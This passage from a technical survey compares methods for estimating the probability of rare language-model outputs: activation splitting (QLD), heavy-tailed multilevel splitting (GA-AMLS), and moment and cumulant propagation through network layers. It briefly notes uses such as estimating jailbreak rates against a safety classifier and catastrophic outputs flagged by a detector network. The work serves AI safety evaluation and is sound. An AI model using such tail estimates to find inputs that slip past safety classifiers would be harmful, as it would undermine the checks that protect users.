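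One could also divide the activation into more than two parts. With k parts, n activations would yield nᵏ combinations, so three parts would turn 65,536 runs into about 280 trillion combinations. Wu explains that he and Hilton chose one direction plus a remainder because the sorting shortcut works for that split, and counting would take longer with other splits. More parts would also require more assumptions of independence, whose errors can accumulate. Wu's thesis gives the example of estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. Treating all 27 rules (one for each row, column and block) as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Accounting exactly for the nine blocks, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

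### Why more samples stop helping

QLD has two main sources of error. If one part contributes much more than the other, the estimate is noisy, but the noise shrinks to zero as n grows. If the parts are dependent, the estimate converges to the wrong number, because the product of the distributions of s and r is not their joint distribution. Increasing n makes the estimates of the two distributions more precise but doesn't remove this error.

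Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples than the standard 2¹⁶. Its performance improved, then levelled off while still worse than importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption is what limits the method. The inference is sound as far as noise is concerned, since an uneven split cannot cause a lasting plateau. However, they describe the result in one sentence and don't say how many samples they used or where the plateau lies.

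The plateau also predates a correction to the code. Parulekar and Liu improved QLD's results by fixing a mistake in the tolerance of the projection routine. A badly chosen direction could have split the activations into parts that were more dependent than necessary, though it could not have produced a plateau through noise alone. The corrected method may therefore level off at a better point, but nobody has published a rerun of the large-sample test.

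Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs with the corrected code also suggest systematic error. They estimated the probabilities of 264 target tokens five times each. In every combination of model and input distribution, the typical variation between runs of the same token was at most 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%. Errors varied far more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 4 to 60. Sampling noise would make the runs disagree, whereas a wrong assumption about a token would produce nearly the same error every time. The comparison may understate the noise, because the method reuses stored activations, and all five runs would share the same chance fluctuations if they used the same set.

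## Sampling from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations

Gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), which Parulekar and Liu introduced in July 2026, also models activations instead of text. It assumes an explicit formula for their distribution, with heavier tails than a Gaussian, whereas QLD recombines recorded activations. It then works outwards from typical activations to ones that produce the target token, using multilevel splitting, a sampling technique much older than language models.

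### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score s that shows how close a sample is to the event, with the event itself occurring when s reaches zero. For a target token, the logit margin is such a score. The researcher places a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 below the event, and then

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

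Each factor is the chance that a sample which has passed one level also passes the next. If the levels are close together, every factor is large enough to measure by counting the samples that pass.

If 40% of samples pass each level, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 levels, since 0.4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. With 2,000 independent samples per level, each factor has a relative error of √(0.6/(0.4 × 2,000)), or 2.7%. Over 20 levels, the errors combine to √20 × 2.7%, or about 12%. Naive sampling would need almost seven billion runs for the same precision.

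*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) lists two practical difficulties, the choice of levels and the efficient estimation of the conditional probabilities.

 

The usual solution to the first difficulty is to choose the levels from the samples. The algorithm sorts the current scores and sets the next level at the value exceeded by a chosen share of them, such as 40%. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) dates splitting to the 1950s and these adaptive levels to the 2000s.

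The second difficulty is getting new samples above a level, since drawing from scratch would rarely produce them. The algorithm copies the samples that passed and moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which accepts or rejects random moves so that the points eventually follow a chosen distribution. If there are too few steps, the copies stay close to their originals, and the next factor is estimated from fewer independent samples than the total number of samples.

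Splitting also depends on the score, because the algorithm discards the ancestors of a hit early if their scores are low. The margin is a natural choice for a single token, but an event like a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules) has no such score. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead scored the internal activations of a safety classifier by their closeness to labelled examples of failure. The scoring rule that had worked best on images of handwritten digits did worse on these activations, so they had to choose another.

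### From images to activations

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used adaptive splitting to estimate how often a small random change to an image's pixels makes a classifier choose a different class. Their score was the logit margin, meaning the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the original class. They mostly used 10,000 points, kept 10% at each level, and moved every copy by up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

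They also tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that exactly 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Naive sampling with ten billion inputs found no violation for the eight rarest, while splitting found violations of all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling.

This method suits pixels, which a program can change by any small amount, but not text, where replacing even one token can change the margin abruptly. Parulekar and Liu therefore search over activations instead of text. They also follow a suggestion by Webb and colleagues to replace purely random steps with steps guided by a gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest.

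### The fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu record activations just before the model's final layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the entries of each activation to a standard mean and spread. A random step from a normalised activation would break this constraint. Unnormalised activations don't have to satisfy it, and the model can normalise each moved point when computing its logits.

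They then whiten the activations because a few raw entries vary far more than the rest. Without whitening, a step of a given size would be tiny for some entries and enormous for others.

For each of the 512 whitened coordinates, they assume a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, centred at 0 with scale 1. Its density is proportional to

(1 + u²/5)⁻³.

This curve resembles a Gaussian in the middle, but its tails fall off much more slowly. A coordinate exceeds 6 about once in 1,100 draws, compared with once in a billion for a Gaussian with variance 1. Fewer degrees of freedom would make the tails heavier, and infinitely many would give a Gaussian. The density of a whole activation is the product of the 512 coordinate densities, so the coordinates are independent.

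### One level at a time

The published procedure has seven steps:

1. Record and whiten the activations of 65,536 random inputs (the calibration activations).
2. Pick 2,000 of the whitened activations as starting points.
3. Compute the logit margin of every point and set the level at the value that the top 40% reach, or at zero if that value is positive.
4. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of points at or above the level.
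5. Drop the points below the level and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
6. Move each point by 900 random steps that keep it at or above the level.
7. Return to step 3, and stop once the level is zero.

The steps follow the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which proposes to move a point u to

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ.

Here π is the fitted density, h sets the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers. If the margin at u′ is below the current level, the point stays where it is. Otherwise the algorithm accepts the move with a probability that corrects for the finite step size, so in the long run the points follow the fitted distribution above the level. During the first 126 steps at each level, the algorithm adjusts h until it accepts about 57% of proposals, the best rate in theory for MALA in high dimensions.

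For the Student-t distribution, the gradient in each coordinate is −6u/(5 + u²). This pulls the point back towards typical activations, and only the rising levels move it towards the target token. The pull is strongest when |u| is about 2.2 and weakens further out, whereas under a Gaussian it would keep growing. Since π has a simple formula, computing the gradient doesn't require a backward pass through the model.

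Parulekar and Liu chose these moves by testing on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure with modest compute. The best version with unguided steps typically had about twice the loss of the best version with MALA, even though it took twice as many steps. This tuning method would also work for a deployed model, because it doesn't require knowing any probabilities in the extreme tail.

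### Independence between coordinates

GA-AMLS relies on the fitted distribution instead of QLD's assumption that the two parts of an activation are independent. But the fitted distribution is a product over coordinates, so GA-AMLS also assumes independence. Its assumption is stronger in one respect, because it treats all 512 coordinates as independent, whereas QLD keeps any dependence among the 511 dimensions of the remainder.

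Whitening removes only correlations, so it does not justify treating the whitened coordinates as independent. The result also depends on how the researcher whitens. Many matrices A satisfy AAᵀ = Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, and they differ by a rotation of the whitened space. Rotation leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged but not a product of Student-t distributions, so each choice of A implies a somewhat different distribution of activations.

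Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the independence assumption remains, but they argue that it is now explicit and that one can replace it, for example with a distribution in which many coordinates become extreme together.

Heavy tails can partly make up for missing dependence. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs make the whole activation three times larger, and the target token requires two coordinates to exceed 9. The true probability is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and QLD gives 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. After whitening, the threshold is 8.66, which a Student-t coordinate with 5 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Two independent coordinates both exceed it with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, which is 1.6 times the true value. This estimate is close by coincidence, because the fitted probability for one coordinate is about 13 times too high and squaring that error happens to offset the missing dependence.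 For a token that required only one coordinate to exceed 9, the estimate would be about 13 times too high.

### What "unbiased" covers

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that adaptive splitting is unbiased if the algorithm can sample perfectly above each level and the score has a continuous distribution. Real runs only approximate perfect sampling. Wang and colleagues note that adaptive levels then leave a small bias proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of points per level.

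For GA-AMLS, the guarantee concerns the fitted distribution. Two probabilities are involved:

- p_D, the chance that an input drawn from D gives an activation in the acceptance region.
- p_π, the chance that a point drawn from the fitted distribution π lies in that region.

Ideal splitting gives an unbiased estimate of p_π, but the goal is to estimate p_D. The two are equal only if π matches the distribution of the model's activations where the target token occurs.

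The difference can be large even when the activations are exactly Gaussian. Suppose they are, and the model outputs the target token when an evenly weighted sum of all 512 whitened coordinates is six standard deviations above its mean. The true probability is 10⁻⁹. A Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and scale 1 has a variance of 5/3 instead of 1, so the threshold is only 4.65 standard deviations above the mean under the fitted distribution. The fitted probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 2,000 times too high. Using more points or more steps would make the algorithm's estimates more consistent but would not correct this error.

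The published procedure also estimates something slightly different from p_π because it starts from real activations. The first factor therefore describes the distribution of real activations, and only the later factors describe π. This probably matters little, because the first level is in the middle of the distribution and about 40% of real activations pass it.

### Activations that no text produces

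A point that GA-AMLS finds in the acceptance region may have no pre-image (an input that produces that activation). The algorithm moves through a continuous space, but the texts that D can generate produce only a finite set of activations, one per text. An extreme point may not even be near a real activation.

If the acceptance region contains only activations that match no text, the model never outputs the target token under D, but GA-AMLS can still return a positive estimate. Fitting π to activations from D and pulling points towards typical values reduce this problem but don't remove it. QLD has the same limitation, since its synthetic activations need not match any text either.

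This also changes what a hit can prove, because a hit in GA-AMLS is a list of 512 numbers, whereas a violation found by Webb and colleagues is an actual image that fools the classifier. Parulekar and Liu recommend checking the estimates against real inputs.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by running splitting in a space where every point corresponds to a prompt. They draw 200 Gaussian numbers, turn them into 40 vectors, and replace each vector with the nearest token of a second language model, the surrogate. The target model answers the resulting prompt, and a score measures some property of the response, such as its length. They estimated from 3,700 evaluations that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, generates at least 20,000 tokens on about one in 3,000 such prompts.

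One drawback of this method is that its input distribution is artificial. Changing the surrogate altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Each evaluation also requires a full response from the model, whereas GA-AMLS needs only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

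### Repeated runs and mixing

To separate random noise from systematic error, Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of the 264 target tokens they also used to test QLD. In every combination of model and input distribution, the typical standard deviation between runs on the same token was at most 0.10 orders of magnitude, or about 26%. The 12% error calculated above for ideal splitting falls within this range. The error varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 5 to more than 1,000. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in any combination.

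As with QLD, the error is mostly systematic. The upper end of the spread may partly reflect the choice of tokens, because Parulekar and Liu deliberately included 24 that GA-AMLS had badly underestimated in an earlier run.

Poor mixing, meaning that points don't move far enough from their starting positions, could also cause repeatable errors. Parulekar and Liu checked for this by measuring acceptance rates and how long a point's margin stayed correlated with its earlier values. Acceptance rates stayed close to the intended 57%, even in runs that ended far too low. In the runs they displayed, the correlation lasted about 9 to 13 steps, a small fraction of the 900 available at each level.

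These checks rule out the most obvious failures, but a point's margin can change quickly even while the point moves slowly in directions that hardly affect the margin. Giving the fitted distribution heavier tails, or tails shared between coordinates, removed the worst underestimates on the hardest input distribution, which is stronger evidence against poor mixing.

### Cost

GA-AMLS takes roughly 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target token and uses 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations. On the two-layer model, one estimate took about 408 seconds with GA-AMLS and 1.33 seconds with QLD. At those rates, running all 5,926 benchmark test cases one after another would take about 28 days with GA-AMLS and just over two hours with QLD. These times exclude recording the calibration activations, which both methods do once for each combination of model and input distribution.

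Most of the computation goes into margins. For a token with probability 10⁻⁸, 2,000 points each take 900 steps at about 20 levels, for a total of about 36 million proposed moves. Each proposal requires computing all 48,262 logits to find the highest one among the other tokens, which takes about 49 million operations. The total is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, the same order of magnitude as the roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ that Parulekar and Liu report. QLD needs about 3 × 10¹² operations because it finds the accepted range for each remainder directly instead of testing millions of moves.

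GA-AMLS is also about three to seven times slower than Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods, even though those run the whole model. It could compare better on larger models, because each GA-AMLS step uses only the end of the network. The time per step therefore depends on the width and vocabulary size but not on the number of layers, while every importance sampling run passes through every layer.

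## Propagating means and covariances through layers

Moment propagation uses a calculation from the weights instead of sampled activations. Its second-order form, also known as covariance propagation or moment matching, starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs. It then computes the mean and covariance of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, up to the logits. Most work on it concerns multilayer perceptrons and image networks, and much of it comes from researchers who wanted to know how input noise affects a network's output.

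### One layer at a time

A layer of a multilayer perceptron first computes y = Wx + b from its input vector x, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. It then applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of y. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry together with its activation function is called a neuron.

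The linear step is simple. If x has mean μₓ and covariance matrix Σₓ, then

μ_y = Wμₓ + b and Σ_y = WΣₓWᵀ.

Both formulas are exact for any distribution.

The nonlinear step requires an assumption, because the mean of ReLU(y) depends on the whole shape of y's distribution. Moment propagation treats y as Gaussian. For an entry with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output of ReLU then has

mean m = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

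variance = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ) − m².

Here φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the density of the standard Gaussian, and Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean of the output is φ(0), or 0.399. The average square of the input is 1, and ReLU halves it by setting negative inputs to zero, so the variance of the output is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. If μ is three standard deviations above zero, ReLU changes almost nothing, and if μ is three below, the output is nearly always zero.

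### Covariances between neurons

The covariance of two ReLU outputs depends on both inputs at once. Hermite polynomials reduce this problem to a sum. The first few are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and one can write an activation function g as a weighted sum of them:

g(x) = c₀ + c₁x + (c₂/2)(x² − 1) + (c₃/6)(x³ − 3x) + …

These polynomials are useful because of how they behave under Gaussian inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the k-th polynomial of x₁ and the k-th polynomial of x₂ have covariance k!ρᵏ. Polynomials of different orders have covariance zero. Most terms therefore vanish, leaving

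Cov(g(x₁), g(x₂)) = c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2 + c₃²ρ³/6 + …

The coefficient cₖ is the k-th derivative of the output mean with respect to the input mean. For ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, c₁ is 0.5, c₂ is 0.399 and c₃ is zero. If the two neurons have different means and variances, each has its own coefficients:

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₖ (ρᵏ/k!) × (σᵢᵏ ∂ᵏmᵢ/∂μᵢᵏ) × (σⱼᵏ ∂ᵏmⱼ/∂μⱼᵏ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here zᵢ is the output of neuron i and mᵢ is its mean.

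For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.5, the first two terms give 0.125 + 0.020 = 0.145, close to the exact covariance of 0.1453. A neuron's own variance is the case ρ = 1, where the same two terms give 0.250 + 0.080 = 0.330, compared with the exact value of 0.341. The approximation is worse here because the omitted terms contain higher powers of ρ, which don't shrink when ρ = 1.

The difference is larger in wide random networks, where the correlation between two neurons is typically about 1/√n in a layer of width n. At width 256 this is about 0.06, and the first term alone gives the covariance to within about 2% but underestimates the variance by 27%. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances exactly and use only the first term for covariances. When they truncated the series for variances as well, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

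### From moments to a probability

The method produces a mean and a variance for each output logit and a covariance for each pair. If a logit has mean m and standard deviation s, the estimated probability that it exceeds a threshold T is Φ((m − T)/s).

Comparing a target token t with a single rival r requires the distribution of the target's logit minus the rival's, which has mean m_t − m_r and variance s_t² + s_r² − 2Cov(t, r). For example, suppose the target's logit has mean 2 and variance 1.5, the rival's has mean 12 and variance 4, and their covariance is 0.75. The difference then has mean −10 and standard deviation 2, so the target's logit is higher with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Ignoring the covariance would raise the standard deviation to 2.35 and the estimate to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, 35 times higher. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, suggest this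 kind of calculation for estimating how often noise makes a classifier choose a particular wrong class.

A target token has to beat all its rivals at once. If the last activation v is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the probability is the integral of its density over the acceptance region A:

p = ∫_A N(v; μ, Σ) dv.

With tens of thousands of rival tokens, this integral has no simple formula. One can estimate it by sampling from a Gaussian centred on the shortest accepting vector and reweighting the samples, which requires running only the end of the network. Wu and Hilton note in their slides, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, that this step can take less compute than running the whole model, for instance when an analytic formula exists. The shortest accepting vector also gives a quick upper bound on p. If its length is L, every whitened activation in the acceptance region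 has a component of at least L in its direction. Under the Gaussian, p is therefore at most Φ(−L), or about one in a billion if L is 6.

### From variances to exact covariances

In 1999, Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published the ReLU formulas for the mean and variance and similar formulas for several other activation functions. They were working on belief networks, models whose units are random variables.

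Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, applied the formulas to deep image networks. They tracked one mean and one variance per neuron and treated the neurons as independent, so the linear step only multiplies variances by squared weights. They tested this on a network that estimates motion between video frames. This slowed the network from 106 to 38 frames per second, compared with 3 for a method that estimated uncertainty from 30 random runs. The average error on one set of films fell from 4.58 to 4.39 pixels, and the predicted uncertainty was high where the actual error was high.

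Gast and Roth trained their networks with the propagation built in, so good results are weak evidence that the variances were right. Kuang and Lin point out that a network can learn weights that compensate for a wrong formula. This can't happen in an already trained model, because its weights are fixed.

Tracking only variances can also produce large errors. In an example from Kuang and Lin, m neurons all carry the same standard Gaussian value and the next layer averages them. The average has variance 1, but a method that treats the neurons as independent calculates 1/m. With 100 neurons, that method would put the chance of the average exceeding 0.6 at one in a billion, when the true chance is 27%.

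Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem derived an exact ReLU covariance in 2018, but only for Gaussians with mean zero. They replaced deep networks with piecewise-linear approximations. The general series above comes from Wright, Nakahira and Moura's *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024). They checked it on pairs of ReLU neurons whose inputs had variance 1, correlation 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an approximation that Anqi Wu and others proposed in 2019.

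Wright and colleagues also compared their method with that of Bibi and colleagues on whole networks, using random ReLU networks and a classifier trained on handwritten digits, all with Gaussian noise in the input. They estimated the true output variance from 75,000 samples, divided it by the calculated variance, and repeated each test 200 times. A perfect method would give a ratio of 1.

| Network | Average ratio, Wright and colleagues | Average ratio, Bibi and colleagues |
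|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected, 4 layers | 1.010 | 1.155 |
| Random, fully connected, 8 layers | 1.016 | 1.067 |
| Random, convolutional, 4 layers | 1.007 | 1.222 |
| Random, convolutional, 8 layers | 1.009 | 1.184 |
| Trained digit classifier, range over 10 logits | 1.001 to 1.009 | 1.38 to 1.73 |

These differences have a larger effect in the tail. If the output were exactly Gaussian, a ratio of 1.01 would make the estimate for a five-sigma event about 12% too low, and a ratio of 1.5 would make it about 600 times too low. The result for the trained classifier is encouraging, but each test covered one image with noise added, a much narrower distribution than the varied texts in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

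Kuang and Lin replaced the series with exact closed formulas for ReLU, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and three other activation functions. Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output and are used in transformers. Handling residual layers requires the covariance between the activation function's input and output. The formulas do not cover attention.

They tested the method on 36 random networks, each at three levels of input variance. They scored it by the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the calculated Gaussian and one with the true output mean and covariance. They mainly compared it with linearisation, which replaces each layer with its tangent at the mean and so treats a ReLU neuron with a negative mean input, for example, as always zero. With large input variance, the divergence for linearisation was typically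 about 340 times that of exact moment matching. Two versions of a method that runs a few chosen points through the network had divergences 33 and 2,000 times that of exact moment matching.

In wide random networks, computing covariances exactly adds little accuracy, because correlations are small and the first term of the series is nearly sufficient. Wu and colleagues show that the error from dropping the later terms is of lower order in the width.

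### The cost of tracking covariances

Wu and colleagues count about 7n³L arithmetic operations for full covariance propagation through a ReLU network of width n with L hidden layers. Their version with the fewest operations tracks the means and a single average variance per layer, and takes about 4n²L. Running the network once on one input takes roughly 2n² operations per layer, so this version takes about as much computation as two runs, and full covariance propagation about as much as 3.5n runs. Tracking a separate variance for every neuron, as Gast and Roth do, also takes only as much computation as a few runs.

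Propagating full covariances takes about as much computation as 1,800 runs of the network at width 512, and about 35,000 runs at width 10,000. A layer of width 10,000 also has about 50 million distinct variances and covariances to store. The computation is still far less than the billions of runs needed to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event by counting. The main obstacle to estimating rare events in these networks is therefore accuracy.

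### Why exact moments are not enough

With Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, exact moment matching gives the true mean and covariance of the output. The tail estimate can still be wrong, because ReLU outputs are not Gaussian and weighted sums of them generally aren't either.

The pair of inputs with correlation 0.5 shows how large the error can be. If the next layer adds the two ReLU outputs, the sum has mean 0.798 and variance 2 × 0.341 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.972, both exact. A Gaussian with these moments exceeds 5 with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the true probability is 1.9 × 10⁻³, about 190 times higher. Nearly all sums above 5 occur when both inputs are positive, in which case the sum is x₁ + x₂, which has variance 3. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, which lowers the variance but leaves the upper tail almost unchanged. Ignoring the covariance would make the estimate about 11,000 times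 too low.

A Gaussian approximation can also overestimate a probability. Kuang and Lin construct a network whose hidden neuron takes the value 0 or 2 with equal probability. The network's output is nonzero only if the hidden value exceeds 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both 1, exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time.

In networks with more than one hidden layer, the next ReLU step also uses the wrong distribution, so the means and covariances themselves become inexact. The usual justification for the Gaussian approximation is the central limit theorem, since each entry of y is a sum over many neurons, and sums of many weakly related quantities tend towards a Gaussian. Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, show that with independent random weights, cumulants of order r shrink like N^(1−r/2)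 in a layer of width N, so third-order cumulants fall as 1/√N and fourth-order ones as 1/N. Training makes weights depend on one another, which breaks the independence assumption, but Fischer and colleagues also derive conditions under which the Gaussian approximation still holds.

They tested the approximation on a simple classification task with inputs drawn from four Gaussian clusters. They propagated a separate mean and covariance for each cluster and combined the resulting Gaussians at the output. Across 50 networks, the calculated output distribution was close to the observed one. The discrepancy grew mildly with depth and was larger in trained networks than in random ones, but it remained modest. Their measure was again based on KL divergence, which mostly reflects typical outputs, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones. Propagating each group separately would remove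 the grouping error in the earlier "icl" example, but it requires knowing the groups in advance.

*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) describes a related remedy for networks that repeatedly take their own output as input. Propagating a single Gaussian became unstable over long sequences, so the method instead tracks 100 particles, each with its own moments, and resamples them every ten steps.

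Kuang and Lin prove a bound on the error for small input variances. Halving the spread of the inputs reduces the error of exact moment matching sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for linearisation. But the bound requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it covers only errors in the averages of smooth functions of the output. A rare-event probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

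Wu and colleagues tested methods on rare events directly by estimating how often a neuron in a random network exceeds a high threshold. One baseline measured the neuron's mean and variance by sampling and then assumed a Gaussian distribution, much as GLD does. It performed about as well as covariance propagation. They conclude that most of the error comes from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, so more accurate means and variances would not help much.

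### Modelling activations layer by layer

In a September 2024 Alignment Research Center essay, Mark Xu applies this scheme to catastrophic failures of AI systems. He assumes that a second neural network can detect catastrophic outputs, and treats the model and this detector as one network that outputs 0 or 1. The estimate is the probability that the combined network outputs 1.

Xu describes two families of distributions, the first of which is the Gaussians. The Gaussian with the lowest KL divergence from a layer's output is the one with the same mean and covariance, so choosing the best fit at each layer amounts to covariance propagation.

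The second family represents an activation as a sum of features:

v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ.

The vectors vⱼ are fixed directions, and the strengths aⱼ are independent random numbers that need not be Gaussian. This description could capture rare combinations. In Xu's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if an output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

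Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for studying language models, also break activations down into features, but they learn these from sampled activations, which are unlikely to include any catastrophic ones. Xu instead proposes to derive each layer's features from those of the previous layer by formula. The accompanying technical note, *Analytically Learning VAEs* (2024), does this for networks in which each layer adds at most one direction of nonlinearity, and calls its own applicability "fairly narrow". Another difficulty is that KL divergence is an average, so a feature that matters only for catastrophic inputs hardly affects it, and the fitting procedure may leave that feature out. Xu leaves open what measure should replace it.

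The essay also identifies two flaws in the layer-by-layer approach itself. The first is that it discards information about how each number was computed. Xu's example uses a complicated, random-looking function h that equals 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. A simple distribution over the first layer's activations cannot represent the link between x and h(x), so it treats them as independent. Under that assumption, the two results agree only half the time, so the estimate is 0.5 instead of 1.

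The second flaw is that the fitted distribution can include activations that no input can produce. A network might check whether its activations are consistent with one another. Real inputs would always pass this check, but the fitted distribution would give some probability to failing it, and the estimate could then be far from the truth.

Excluding impossible activations creates a different problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on all N possible inputs or to output 1 on exactly one of them, and it is infeasible to find out which. A reasonable estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). But if the function always outputs 0, every distribution over activations that really occur gives an output of 1 zero probability. A method restricted to such distributions cannot tell the two cases apart, so it would generally have to estimate zero in both.

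Xu's tentative answer is to drop the requirement that an estimate come from an actual probability distribution. A method could track only a set of moments, even if no distribution could have those moments. At the time of the essay, none of the centre's experiments with this general approach had beaten importance sampling.

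## Higher-order cumulants and wide random networks

Cumulant propagation extends covariance propagation to third and higher orders. It tracks a set of moments even if no probability distribution has them, as Xu suggested. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center developed it for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. In wide networks with few layers, it estimates average outputs and the probabilities of rare outputs more accurately than naive sampling does with similar computation.

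### Beyond means and covariances

Cumulants split the average of a product into parts that come from smaller groups of variables. To write the average of k variables' product this way, list every way of dividing the variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each division, and add up the results. For one and two variables, this gives

E[Xᵢ] = κ[Xᵢ],

E[XᵢXⱼ] = κ[Xᵢ]κ[Xⱼ] + κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ].

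The cumulant of a single variable is therefore its mean. The cumulant of a pair is their covariance, which is the average product minus the product of the means.

The third-order cumulant κ[Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ] is what remains of E[XᵢXⱼXₖ] after subtracting the terms that come from means and covariances. If all three variables are the same, it measures skewness and is positive when the upper tail is longer than the lower one. The output of a ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input has a third cumulant of about 0.33. Such skewness is the main reason the Gaussian estimate for the sum of two ReLU outputs in the earlier example was 190 times too low. The fourth cumulant of a variable with mean zero is E[X⁴] − 3Var(X)², and heavy tails make it positive.

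### From one layer to the next

The algorithm starts with the input distribution. Its inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are zero.

Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes cumulants in a simple way. If y = Wx, then

κ[yᵢ, yⱼ, yₖ] = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ W_kc κ[xₐ, xᵦ, x_c],

where the sum runs over all a, b and c (β stands for b in the subscripts). This is exact, and the same pattern holds at every order. For second-order cumulants it is the formula WΣWᵀ. In a layer of width n there are nʳ cumulants of order r, and updating them takes on the order of nʳ⁺¹ operations.

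The activation function g requires a series. For the mean output of one neuron, it begins

E[g(z)] ≈ c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

Here c₀ is what the mean output would be if z were Gaussian, the other cₖ are the Hermite coefficients from the covariance series (derivatives of c₀ with respect to the mean of z), and κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of z. There are no terms with c₁ or c₂ because the Gaussian has the same mean and variance as z.

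Suppose z has mean −1, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.3. If z were Gaussian, the mean of ReLU(z) would be 0.083. The coefficient c₃ is 0.242, so the skewness adds 0.3 × 0.242 / 6 ≈ 0.012, or about 15%.

Covariances and higher cumulants of the outputs have similar series. The covariance of outputs i and j, for example, gains a term

½ c₂⁽ⁱ⁾ c₁⁽ʲ⁾ κ[zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ]

and a matching one with i and j exchanged. Wu and colleagues derive a general formula in which every term corresponds to a diagram, much like the diagrams physicists use in statistical mechanics. Each output neuron is a circle containing some points, and links join the points. A circle contributes a Hermite coefficient and a link contributes a cumulant of the inputs. Only diagrams that connect all the circles count, because a cumulant measures what the variables have in common. The formula also leaves out links that join one or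 two points within a single circle, since the coefficients already include each neuron's mean and variance.

### The cutoff and the problem of repeated neurons

The series are infinite, so Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order K and, roughly speaking, track only cumulants up to that order. With K = 1 the algorithm tracks means, K = 2 adds covariances, and K = 3 adds third-order cumulants.

A cutoff works in wide random networks because higher cumulants are small there. Suppose a layer has n independent neurons, and the weights to the next layer have random signs and a typical size of 1/√n. A third-order cumulant of three different neurons in the next layer is then a sum of n terms of size n^(−3/2). The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is only about √n times as large as one term, which makes it about 1/n. The same reasoning gives n^(−3/2) for a fourth-order cumulant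 of four different neurons.

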